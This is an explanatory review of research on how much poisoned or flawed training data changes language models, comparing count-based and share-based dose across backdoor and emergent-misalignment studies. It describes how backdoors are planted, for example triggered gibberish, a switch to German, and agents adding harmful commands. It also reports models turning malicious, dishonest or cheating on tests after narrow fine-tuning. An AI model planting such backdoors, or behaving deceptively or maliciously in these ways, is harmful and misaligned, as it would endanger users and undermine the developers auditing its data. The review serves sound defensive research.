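# Absolute versus proportional dose in data poisoning and narrow fine-tuning

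## What "dose" can mean when a model learns from bad examples

Language models learn their behaviour from the text they train on, including behaviour their developers do not want. An attacker may plant harmful examples in the training data, or wrong answers may get in by accident. In both cases, the practical question is how large a dose of bad material it takes to change the finished model. Researchers state the dose in two main ways, as the number of bad examples (the absolute dose) or as their share of the training data (the proportional dose).

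Two results suggest that it matters whether dose means the number of bad examples or their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes with 250 documents, just 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, mixed correct and incorrect examples in various proportions, and their model became broadly malicious only once the incorrect share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%.

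As a share, 25% is roughly 156,000 times 0.00016%. The counts are much closer, because the training sets of Wang and colleagues held 6,000 examples, so 25% means 1,500 examples, or six times 250. Neither comparison is fair as it stands, since the two teams trained different models, at different stages, to do different things. Even the percentages have different units, as the smaller one is a share of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and the larger one is a share of examples. Still, changing the unit removes most of a gap of five orders of magnitude, which is a good reason to sort out the units first.

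### Training, poisoning and broad traits

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers they want. The 250-document result comes from pretraining and the 25% to 75% result from fine-tuning, although Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments.

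Training works the same way in both stages. The training program takes a small group of examples, called a batch, and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make the text in the batch more probable. Each adjustment is a training step. An epoch is one full pass through the data, and a run may last one epoch or many.

Poisoning means tampering with training data to change what the model does. The best-studied result is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied made models produce gibberish in the pretraining runs and comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse in the fine-tuning runs. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of prompts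 containing the trigger that produce the behaviour.

Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on one limited task or topic. It can unexpectedly change how the model answers questions on other topics. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank. A change like this, on prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, is a broad trait shift. It is called emergent misalignment when the training examples were flawed or harmful and the shift is towards harmful or malicious answers.

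Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add the condition that the shift must be a real change of behaviour, not just a loss of competence. They also warn that the misalignment rate, which is the share of sampled answers that a grader judges misaligned, depends on the questions, the grader and the cut-off. A threshold such as "25% bad data" therefore depends partly on the grader, since a stricter one will register the same drift only at a higher dose. Wang and colleagues deliberately used a stricter grader than the one in the original work on emergent misalignment.

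Researchers have not settled why the effects of narrow training spread at all. Wang and colleagues explain it through personas, which are consistent characters, with linked traits, that a model can adopt in its answers. They propose that the model learns many personas during pretraining, some of them nasty. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a nasty persona because that persona makes bad advice more probable, and this also brings out its other traits. Domingues and colleagues list this as one of several competing explanations. Others are based on the intent or context that the data imply, or on properties of the training process.

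### Four measures of dose

Call a training example bad if it shows the unwanted behaviour, whether an attacker planted it or it got there by accident, and call every other example in the same run clean. Write b for the number of bad examples and c for the number of clean ones. "Dose" can then mean any of four things:

- the absolute dose, b
- the proportional dose, b / (b + c)
- the number of distinct bad examples, not counting repetitions
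- the number of training steps, which is epochs × (b + c) / batch size

Researchers have usually measured dose as a proportion of the data. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%, and that papers on poisoned fine-tuning often give a ratio without the count. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), which studies accidental errors, also uses proportions and gives 10% to 25% as the dangerous range for incorrect fine-tuning data. Proportions suit someone auditing a dataset, because checking a sample gives an error rate. An attacker has to write and place every document, so the cost of an attack depends on the count.

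The number of distinct bad examples equals b if the training file has no duplicates. A file with 100 bad answers, each copied 15 times, has b = 1,500 but only 100 distinct bad examples. Extra epochs similarly add training steps without showing the model anything new. How much this repetition matters seems to depend on the training method. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports misalignment rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, after each of three epochs. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the average rate on one set of evaluations was 31.9%, then 33.0%, then 33.5%, so tripling the steps raised it by only 1.6 percentage points. With a second method, labelled OPD, the rate rose from 34.8% to 42.2% over the same three epochs.

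All four measures treat bad examples as interchangeable, but their effects differ. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs on selected subsets, each 5% of a pool of harmful examples. One subset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and another produced only 20%. Removing 20% of the harmful examples could lower the rate by 5 points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones were removed. A dose given as a count therefore averages over whatever examples the researchers happened to use, and comparisons of counts between papers with different data are imprecise by at least the variation seen here.

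### Why no measure can move alone

The measures are tied together by arithmetic. Take the formula for steps and substitute the share p = b / (b + c):

steps = epochs × b / (p × batch size)

If the batch size and the number of epochs are fixed, any two of the number of bad examples, their share of the dataset, and the number of training steps determine the third, so an experimenter can't change one without changing at least one of the others.

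Suppose a training set has 1,500 bad examples among 6,000, and the model trains for one epoch in batches of 4. The share of bad examples is 25% and the run takes 1,500 steps. If we add clean examples until the same 1,500 bad ones sit among 60,000, the share drops to 2.5% and the run takes 15,000 steps. The absolute dose is unchanged, but the proportional dose is a tenth of what it was and the training is ten times as long. If the second model behaves better, the cause might be the lower share, but it could also be the 13,500 additional steps, nearly all of which push the model towards clean answers.

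There are ways to hold the number of steps at 1,500, but each has a drawback. If the longer run stops early, the model trains on only about 150 of the 1,500 bad examples. Raising the batch size from 4 to 40 still leaves one bad example in each batch on average. But in the usual set-up a training step averages over its batch, so that example supplies a fortieth of the adjustment instead of a quarter.

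A finer measure of dose is the number of steps whose batch contains at least one bad example. In this example, with random shuffling and a 25% share of bad examples, a batch of 4 contains none with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32, so about 1,025 of the 1,500 steps include at least one. At a 2.5% share, about 1,445 of 15,000 steps do, so dilution spreads the same bad examples over more steps. This may matter because when Souly and colleagues packed bad examples densely into batches in some of their runs, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They hypothesize that learning a backdoor takes a certain number of successive steps on bad data.

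*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) gives enough settings to check the formula against real runs. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, another small open model, on number lists written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. They then tested whether a trigger would make the fine-tuned model answer in German. The lists contain no German, so they are "bad examples" only in a loose sense. With 5,000 of these lists, 100,000 clean ones, ten epochs and batches of 128, the formula gives 8,203 steps. The paper reports 8,210, which is the exact count if every epoch ends on a partly filled batch. The 5,000 lists alone would take about 400 steps. Diluting them from 100% to 4.8% of the data therefore also increases the number of training steps twentyfold, which the paper lists among its limitations.

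### Four experimental designs

Since something else always moves, what an experiment can show depends on what the experimenters kept constant.

| Design | What else changes | What it can separate | What stays tangled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size constant, share varied | Bad count rises exactly with the share; steps stay the same | Dose from length of training | Count and share |
| Bad count constant, clean data added | Share falls; steps rise | Count from share, if the effect stays level | Lower share, extra steps and the content of the clean data, if the effect changes |
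| Share constant, total size varied | Bad count and steps rise together | Share from everything that grows with the dataset | Count and steps |
| Steps constant, number of distinct bad examples varied | Repetitions of each example fall as variety rises | Variety from length of training | Variety and repetition |

Adding clean data to a fixed number of bad examples is the most direct test of whether share matters. If the effect stays level while the share falls a hundredfold, share is very unlikely to be driving it, unless something else grew by just the right amount to compensate. A weaker effect is harder to interpret because several explanations remain open. Souly and colleagues used this design in fine-tuning, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, a single epoch and batches of 32, so the clean data alone account for about 31 to 3,125 steps. For every bad example, they also added a harmful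 request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The clean data they varied independently were ordinary harmless instructions, so "count" in these runs means the number of bad examples together with an equal number of matching refusals.

Keeping the share of bad examples constant while the dataset grows tests whether a percentage has the same effect at every scale. At a 10% share, totals of 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples contain 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 bad ones. Clarke and colleagues varied the share at each of those three totals and found that the same share could produce a high rate of German answers in a large training set and none in a small one. The percentage alone therefore does not predict the outcome for that backdoor. This comparison cannot show whether the extra bad examples or the extra training steps made the difference.

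Clarke and colleagues also trained on bad examples alone in two ways, to separate the effect of variety from that of training length. Some runs used 5,000 lists for 8,210 steps, or around 205 passes over the same material, while others used 100,000 lists for 7,820 steps, or ten passes. The first kind never produced a German answer, and the second did so at most 4.0% of the time, so twenty times the variety made very little difference in this setting. The comparison covers only one backdoor in one small model, and the number of distinct examples could easily matter more for a trait that has to generalise across topics.

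Research on broad traits has mostly used the remaining design, a constant total with a varying share. Every run takes the same number of steps, so longer training can't explain the result, and the design answers the question a data auditor would ask about a dataset of that size. But when the total is fixed at 6,000, as in the mixtures of Wang and colleagues, each percentage point added to the share also adds 60 bad examples. A curve drawn at a single total size therefore can't show whether 1,500 bad examples would have the same effect among 60,000 or no effect at all.

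## A near-constant number of documents for a backdoor

The 0.1% share assumed in earlier work on poisoned pretraining comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2024), which used it to plant backdoors with several different malicious aims. The share was plausible, since Carlini and colleagues had estimated in 2023 that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which comes to about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. Souly and colleagues object that even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an unrealistic amount of text to poison.

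Their objection follows from how developers choose the size of a training set. A common rule, Chinchilla-optimal training, uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (adjustable number) in the model. The table applies this rule to the four model sizes that Souly and colleagues trained, counting each poisoned document as 1,680 tokens, the average in their runs.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
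|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

If an attack needs a 0.1% share of the training data, the attacker needs 22 times as many documents to backdoor the largest model as the smallest. Growth in training data then protects large models, whereas it gives no protection if the attack needs a fixed number of documents. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish these cases because they trained all their models on the same number of tokens, so 0.1% was always the same amount of poison.

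### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 documents

Souly and colleagues trained each of the four sizes from scratch on its Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They ran each of these 24 configurations with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

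The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it immediately after pretraining. Other backdoors, such as one that makes a model comply with harmful requests, can only be measured after further training has taught the model to refuse.

Their measure was perplexity, which describes how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a passage the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

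perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were picking each token from 50 equally likely ones. Fluent text has low perplexity, and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues had the model continue 300 held-out text excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text had visibly degraded by that point.

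With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for models of every size, while with 100 the attack failed on all of them. The threshold for this backdoor therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents. The number 250 is well known partly because it was the middle of the three values the researchers tried.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published curves alongside the paper that slightly narrow the range for how many documents are needed. In the 250-document runs on the standard amount of data, perplexity began to climb after about 110 poisoned documents for the 2B model, 140 to 150 for the 7B and 13B models, and 190 for the 600M model. These numbers differ by less than a factor of two and do not rise with dataset size. They also explain why 100 documents failed, since those runs ended before the climb would have started.

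This comparison is complicated by the fact that model size and dataset size grow together. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, and Bowen and colleagues (2024), whose work Souly and colleagues discuss, found that they are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that clean text may dilute the poison, and that the larger models' faster learning happens to cancel the dilution.

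The runs on half and double the standard data change the amount of clean text without changing the model. For the 600M model, the climb came after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents whether the model trained on 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. The 2B model showed the same pattern at a slightly lower count. These results are good evidence against strong dilution, but they cover only a fourfold range of clean data, while the headline comparison covers a 22-fold range. For the rest of that range, the pretraining runs can't show whether clean text has no effect or a small effect that model size offsets.

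The distinction makes no practical difference to someone trying to poison a real model, because developers do give larger models more data. It matters when asking whether the poisoned share of the training data has any effect of its own, and the experiments on a single model are more useful for testing that.

### One model, different shares

Souly and colleagues ran a less compute-intensive series of experiments on Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers released its intermediate checkpoints. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. This targeted change leaves the text coherent, whereas gibberish is a collapse of the model's output, so the experiments also tested whether the near-constant number of documents depends on the behaviour being crude.

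Each run lasted 300 steps with 1,024 examples per batch, and the share of bad examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. In runs of equal size, a larger share also means a larger number of bad examples. To separate the two, Souly and colleagues tested the model repeatedly during each run and plotted the attack success rate against the number of bad examples it had been trained on so far. The model reaches its 300th bad example in the sixth step at a 5% share, but only around step 293 at 0.1%, after training on about fifty times as much clean text.

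The success rates of the different runs nearly coincided when plotted this way, except in runs where the poisoned batches had a high density of bad examples. A separate check varied how much clean text the model was trained on before the poisoning began. Checkpoints taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches all acquired the backdoor within about four batches containing only bad examples.

Souly and colleagues tested a wider range of clean data in their fine-tuning experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples in the mix. They ran each setting five times and reported the median. The success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed it.

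In this design, the number of matched refusals, the clean examples that most directly contradict the backdoor, always equalled the number of bad examples. Only the unrelated data grew to 100,000. The Llama runs therefore show that unrelated data do not dilute a backdoor, but they did not test how 100,000 refusals would affect a backdoor trained with 100 bad examples.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and got the same result, although this model needed more bad examples than Llama. The reason for the difference is unclear because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models.

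They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo the switch to German. The clean examples were general questions in English with English answers, and there were no matched refusals. At total sizes of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 bad examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The runs were expensive, so most settings had two runs and many at the largest size had only one. A dataset-size effect of ten or twenty bad examples could have gone undetected with so few runs, but a proportional effect would have been clear because it would have raised the requirement from 50 to 5,000.

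### How weakly the count depends on dataset size

Souly and colleagues also fitted curves to these results. They used symbolic regression, a program that searches through combinations of simple operations for a short formula that matches the data. For the German task on GPT-3.5-turbo it produced

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where b is the number of bad examples and n is the size of the whole dataset, b + c.

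With no bad examples, the exponent 0.9^b equals 1 and the success rate is 2/n, which is close to zero. Each further bad example multiplies the exponent by 0.9. As the exponent shrinks towards zero, the success rate climbs towards 1, because any positive number raised to the power zero is 1. Solving for the number of bad examples needed to reach a success rate s gives

b = [ ln ln(n/2) − ln ln(1/s) ] / ln(1/0.9)

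Dataset size enters the formula through a double logarithm, so it has very little influence. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 bad examples at n = 1,000, 35 at n = 10,000 and 37 at n = 100,000. Raising the requirement by another ten would take a dataset of about 60 trillion examples. That figure illustrates how slowly a double logarithm grows and should not be taken as a forecast.

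These values are too low. The formula puts the number in the thirties, but GPT-3.5-turbo needed 50 to 90 bad examples. Rounding can account for much of the gap. If the published 0.9 stands for anything between 0.85 and 0.95, the requirement at n = 1,000 could be anywhere from about 20 to about 65. Rounding doesn't affect the relative change, because the base of the exponent cancels when one requirement is divided by the other. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the count by about 17% whatever the base, so the curve is still useful for showing how weakly the count depends on n.

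The Llama runs gave a curve of the same type, 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b). It levels off at a success rate of 86%, and the number of bad examples needed for 80% success rises from about 30 to about 34 over the same range of n. For the Pythia runs, the search returned a formula that does not include n.

Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit almost as well, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different formula. In the German task they had only three dataset sizes to fit, which would make it hard to distinguish between a double logarithm, a very small power of n and no dependence at all.

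### Harder behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors and left open whether more complex behaviours require more poisoned data. Anthropic adds that nobody knows how far the pattern holds in models larger than those in the study. Several papers from 2026 are relevant to these questions.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) come closest to a replication. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to act as an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands. Their backdoor made the agent add a harmful command to the legitimate ones when a prompt met a certain condition. Across 161 runs, they varied the number of bad examples (25 to 3,181) independently of the number of clean ones (795 to 3,181). They counted a run as successful if the harmful command appeared on at least 90% of the prompts that met the condition.

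No run with fewer than 750 bad examples succeeded, even where they made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. When Pallakonda and colleagues grouped the runs by share, they found no steady trend. So the count, not the share, again predicts success, but the required count is about ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo needed to switch to German. This may be because the behaviour is more complex. The training set-up may also contribute, since the learning rate alone can change the required count severalfold.

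A single number also makes the threshold look sharper than it is. At one setting near the boundary, four runs that differed only in random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, despite nearly identical training losses. "750 examples" is better read as the point where success becomes possible.

A fourfold range of clean data is a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues. But the test is harder in another respect, because the clean examples were the same conversations as the bad ones, without the triggering condition or the harmful command, and so showed the model when to behave. Adding more of them within that range did not stop the model from learning the backdoor.

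In these runs the absolute dose determined whether a model learned the behaviour, while the balance between bad and clean examples affected whether the behaviour stayed tied to its trigger. When clean examples were at least as numerous as bad ones, 31 of the 36 models that had learned the behaviour showed it on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts. When bad examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit, and the others often issued the harmful command without the trigger.

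Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a similar backdoor during pretraining. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned each into an agent with several rounds of clean training. They measured the backdoor's success after pretraining and after each later round, counting a prompt as a success if the harmful command appeared in at least one of 32 attempts, which is a generous measure.

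Hu and colleagues lowered the share of poison step by step, using one rare trigger and the 4B model. After the last round of clean training, the backdoor worked on 20.0% of prompts at a share of 0.1%, on 0.8% at 0.01%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. Each figure comes from a single run, and they attribute the slight rise at the lowest share to noise. This seems to fit poorly with the 250-document result, since ten times as many documents had almost no effect.

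Part of the discrepancy again comes from the units, since 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens is 500,000 tokens, not much more than the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents. Neither team varied document length separately, so it is uncertain whether the constant is better measured in documents or tokens. These success rates were also measured after extensive clean training, which can weaken a backdoor that the model had learned well. The low rates therefore depend on both how much poison the model needs and how much of the effect survives that training. Because the corpus always had 100 billion tokens, the amount of poison and its share of the corpus fell together, so the steep decline can't be attributed to either one.

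Because the corpus was held constant, all three models were trained on the same poison in the same share, which makes the comparison between model sizes unusually clean. At 0.1%, with a different trigger that occurs in ordinary text, the final success rate was 13.1% for the 0.6B model, 51.9% for the 1.7B model and 92.7% for the 4B model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where a model with 7 billion parameters acquired a backdoor from fewer bad examples than one with 1.5 billion, although with only one to four seeds per setting. Both results make it more plausible that larger models' faster learning offset some mild dilution in the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues.

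A more complex trigger can also require more training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments in which the behaviour should appear only if the prompt contains all of k particular strings, with k between 1 and 10. The number of examples needed grew with k. At k = 9, some runs failed to learn the rule from 10,000 examples, and at k = 10, most did. So a count that stays constant as clean data grow can still vary widely between backdoors, and the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour with one simple trigger.

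### A preference without a trigger

All of these experiments concern behaviour that depends on a trigger. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied something closer to an opinion, without using a trigger. They poisoned pretraining data with short texts that favour one company over a competitor, then checked which company the model preferred in 20 new pairs of statements.

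They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, with 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens from the poisoned texts. At a given share, the shift in preference before any fine-tuning was roughly the same across model sizes, most clearly at the higher shares. The largest model trained on 20 times as many tokens as the smallest, and therefore on 20 times as many poisoned tokens at the same share. If only the number of bad examples mattered, one would expect the larger models to show a stronger preference, at least until the effect reached its maximum.

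The stable effect may mean that an untriggered preference depends on the share of poisoned texts. But for each pair of companies, Graf and colleagues used the same 40 texts at every model size and repeated them to reach the required share. The effect could therefore also be stable because a model can learn only so much from 40 distinct texts, however often they are repeated. Graf and colleagues did not run an experiment with a constant number of poisoned texts and a growing corpus, which would help to decide between these explanations.

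A backdoor trigger that appears nowhere else in the corpus has no other text to compete with. Instilling a preference between two well-known companies is plausibly different, because the poisoned documents have to compete with everything else the corpus contains about those companies, and a larger corpus contains more of it.

### Theories of the constant count

The share matters for some effects of poisoning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text worsens when a share ε of its pretraining tokens is corrupted. It studied this general damage and did not measure any backdoor. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed a power law, C × ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training length.

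The fractional exponent is surprising because the simplest theory predicts exactly 2. Suppose training brings the model to a smooth minimum of the loss on clean data. Adding a small share ε of poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε. Near the minimum, the loss grows with the square of that distance, so the damage should grow with ε². Halder and colleagues attribute the departure from this prediction to rare but informative examples in the data, and propose that training for a limited time has a related effect. In this reasoning, the number of poisoned documents matters only through their share of the data. That fits damage to ordinary text, where clean and corrupted tokens influence the same predictions.

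In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) study backdoors in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one class and relabels them as the other class. Seddik and Seddik ask how strong the trigger must be, for a given π, for the attack to succeed.

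The trigger affects a purely linear neuron only by shifting the average of the poisoned examples. If π is the poisoned share of the training data and α is the strength of the trigger, training changes the neuron's weights along the trigger direction by an amount proportional to πα. Adding the trigger to a new input shifts that input by α, so the neuron's output moves towards the wrong class by an amount proportional to πα². If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect.

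The other version of the neuron also has a quadratic term whose direction adapts to the data. Seddik and Seddik call this feature learning, and it is meant to represent how real networks develop internal detectors for patterns in their training data. The adapted term becomes a detector for the trigger, and the push towards the wrong class becomes proportional to πα⁴. If the share drops a hundredfold, the trigger now has to be only about 3.2 times as strong to produce the same push. In experiments with small networks on image datasets, feature learners also needed a weaker trigger than networks without feature learning at every share.

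Seddik and Seddik offer this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant count, but it is only a partial explanation. Between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues, the share of poison fell by a factor of about 22 while the trigger stayed the same. To make up for that, the linear neuron would need a trigger 4.7 times as strong and the feature-learning neuron one 2.2 times as strong, so feature learning reduces the role of the share without removing it. Seddik and Seddik also fit their neuron to the exact distribution of the data rather than to a finite sample, so the number of examples does not appear in their equations. Their theory makes a weak dependence on share less surprising, but it can't explain why the gibberish backdoor needed somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, or why that number stayed nearly constant as the corpus grew.

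## Shares of bad data and broad trait shifts

Most of the evidence on broad traits comes from experiments that vary the share of bad data but keep the size of the fine-tuning set constant.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on their mixtures of 6,000 examples to estimate how much of a dataset a developer must verify to avoid emergent misalignment. They mixed secure with insecure code in one series and correct with subtly incorrect health advice in the other. They tested the models on 44 prompts, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards humans or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if it only expressed a desire for more power.

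Models gave misaligned answers when 25% of the health advice examples were incorrect, but for code it took 75%, and the misalignment was still mild. Wang and colleagues warn that this range is not a lower bound, because earlier poisoning research had changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares of bad data.

The gap between 25% and 75% arises partly because the two datasets differ in strength at full dose. When all 6,000 examples were bad, insecure code produced less misalignment than incorrect advice did in any of the domains tested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how they generated the advice and to the tendency of code-trained models to answer with code, which their grader does not classify as misaligned. A weaker dataset needs a higher share of bad examples to reach any fixed detection level, even if its dose curve has the same shape.

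The format of the examples can also greatly change how well they induce misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found this by rewriting the prompts of several datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code, in a different format while keeping the content the same. The requests for help in advice datasets resemble the test questions more than coding tasks do, which may explain some of the difference between the two thresholds.

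### A later threshold in a similar experiment

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* is close to a replication, with the same model and the same total of 6,000 examples. The researchers used data on code, finance, health and law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the examples correct. In every domain except code, they tested each proportion twice, once with obvious errors and once with subtle ones. They trained on each of the resulting 35 mixtures with three random seeds, for one epoch in batches of four.

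The paper's text is inconsistent about low doses. The abstract says that 10% to 25% incorrect data badly hurts performance in the domain but leaves moral alignment intact. The results section reports insignificant effects on both at the same doses, while the conclusion reports a dramatic drop in both at 10%. The plotted results are a better guide, and they show noticeable moral misalignment in finance, health and law only above 75% incorrect data, and none at any share for code. The 10% to 25% range therefore can't be used as a threshold for a broad trait shift.

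Health advice needed more than 75% bad data here, while 25% was enough for Wang and colleagues. The two studies used different data and grading, but the difference in sampling may also matter. This evaluation ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. A model with a 10% chance of giving a malicious answer to each question could therefore score zero, because the harmless answer is always more likely. Wang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, which gives rare answers a chance to appear.

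### Internal changes at 5%

Wang and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to study their models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses these activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any given token. Researchers work out what a feature represents mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

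To find the features behind emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They took the 1,000 most promising features among those whose activation had risen and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o. The feature that most strongly produced misaligned answers, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Suppressing it in the misaligned models made their answers less malicious, so there is good evidence that it helps cause the misalignment.

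In the mixtures with 5% bad data, this feature was already substantially more active for both code and health advice, although measured misalignment was 0%.

The trait shift may begin far below a 25% share of bad data and only become visible at that share. A measured rate of 0% doesn't rule this out, because if none of n independent answers is misaligned, the true rate could still be around 3/n. The measured rate also covers only the prompts in the test, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports mixtures that look harmless on standard questions but not on questions resembling the bad data.

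However, a more active toxic persona feature doesn't always come with broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model scored 0% on their main test, which measures malice. The model had become more deceptive, so the feature was still a sign of something undesirable. At 5% bad data, the feature could likewise reflect a narrower change than the one that appears at 25%.

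Much smaller models show a similar gap between activations and answers. Exploratory runs trained Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3.1-8B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, with the bad share at 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100%. In one middle layer, activations shifted away from those of a model trained only on good advice. The shift at a 5% bad share was 28% as large as the shift at 100%, and at 10% it was 45% as large. But graders flagged a meaningful share of answers to a broad set of open-ended questions only at 100%.

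Replacing those questions with ones optimised to bring out misalignment halved the apparent detection threshold to 50%, even though the models were the same. The activation distances also need some caution, because they show that the model has changed but not how. Learning to give bad medical advice would move the activations even if nothing broader happened.

A better test of whether harmful content causes low-dose changes compares them with the effects of the same share of harmless data. *CANARY* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs contaminated at the same rates with harmful medical advice, a benign legal persona or random tokens. The researchers amplified the effects of fine-tuning on the model's output and measured the highest rate of harmful answers on 30 prompts.

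| Contamination | Harmful medical advice | Benign legal persona | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 26.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 26.7% | 0% | 0% |

With 30 prompts, 13.3% is four answers and 26.7% is eight. Four against none could be chance (p ≈ 0.11, two-sided Fisher's exact test), but eight against none is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.005). The evidence for an effect specific to harmful content is therefore fairly good at 15% and only suggestive at 7.5%. These rates come from amplified output, so they can't be compared with those of Wang and colleagues. They do make it more plausible that a model contains something harmful before it shows up in ordinary sampling.

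### Dishonesty at 1% to 5%

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a much lower threshold for dishonesty. It finds that misaligned samples making up 1% to 5% of an otherwise clean instruction-tuning set are enough to induce substantial dishonesty, and that reducing their share partly reduces the effect.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) added misaligned medical answers to ordinary instruction data, such as a set of 10,000 general examples, and measured the change in the model's score on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. It also trained a control model on the instruction data alone, to separate the effect of the bad answers from that of further training.

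Their ratio is the number of bad examples divided by the number of clean examples, b / c, which differs from the proportional dose, b / (b + c). The two are nearly equal at low doses, where a ratio of 5% is a proportional dose of 4.8%. With 10,000 clean examples, ratios of 1% and 5% correspond to 100 and 500 bad examples, well below the 1,500 that produced misaligned answers in the health mixtures of Wang and colleagues.

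These results are compatible because they concern different traits and different tests. An honesty score can fall as soon as a model becomes slightly less honest, but the rate of malicious answers starts at or near zero and can stay there while the model's tendencies shift. The clean data also differ. The clean examples of Wang and colleagues demonstrate correct answers in the same domain, whereas general instructions don't indicate whether medical advice should be correct.

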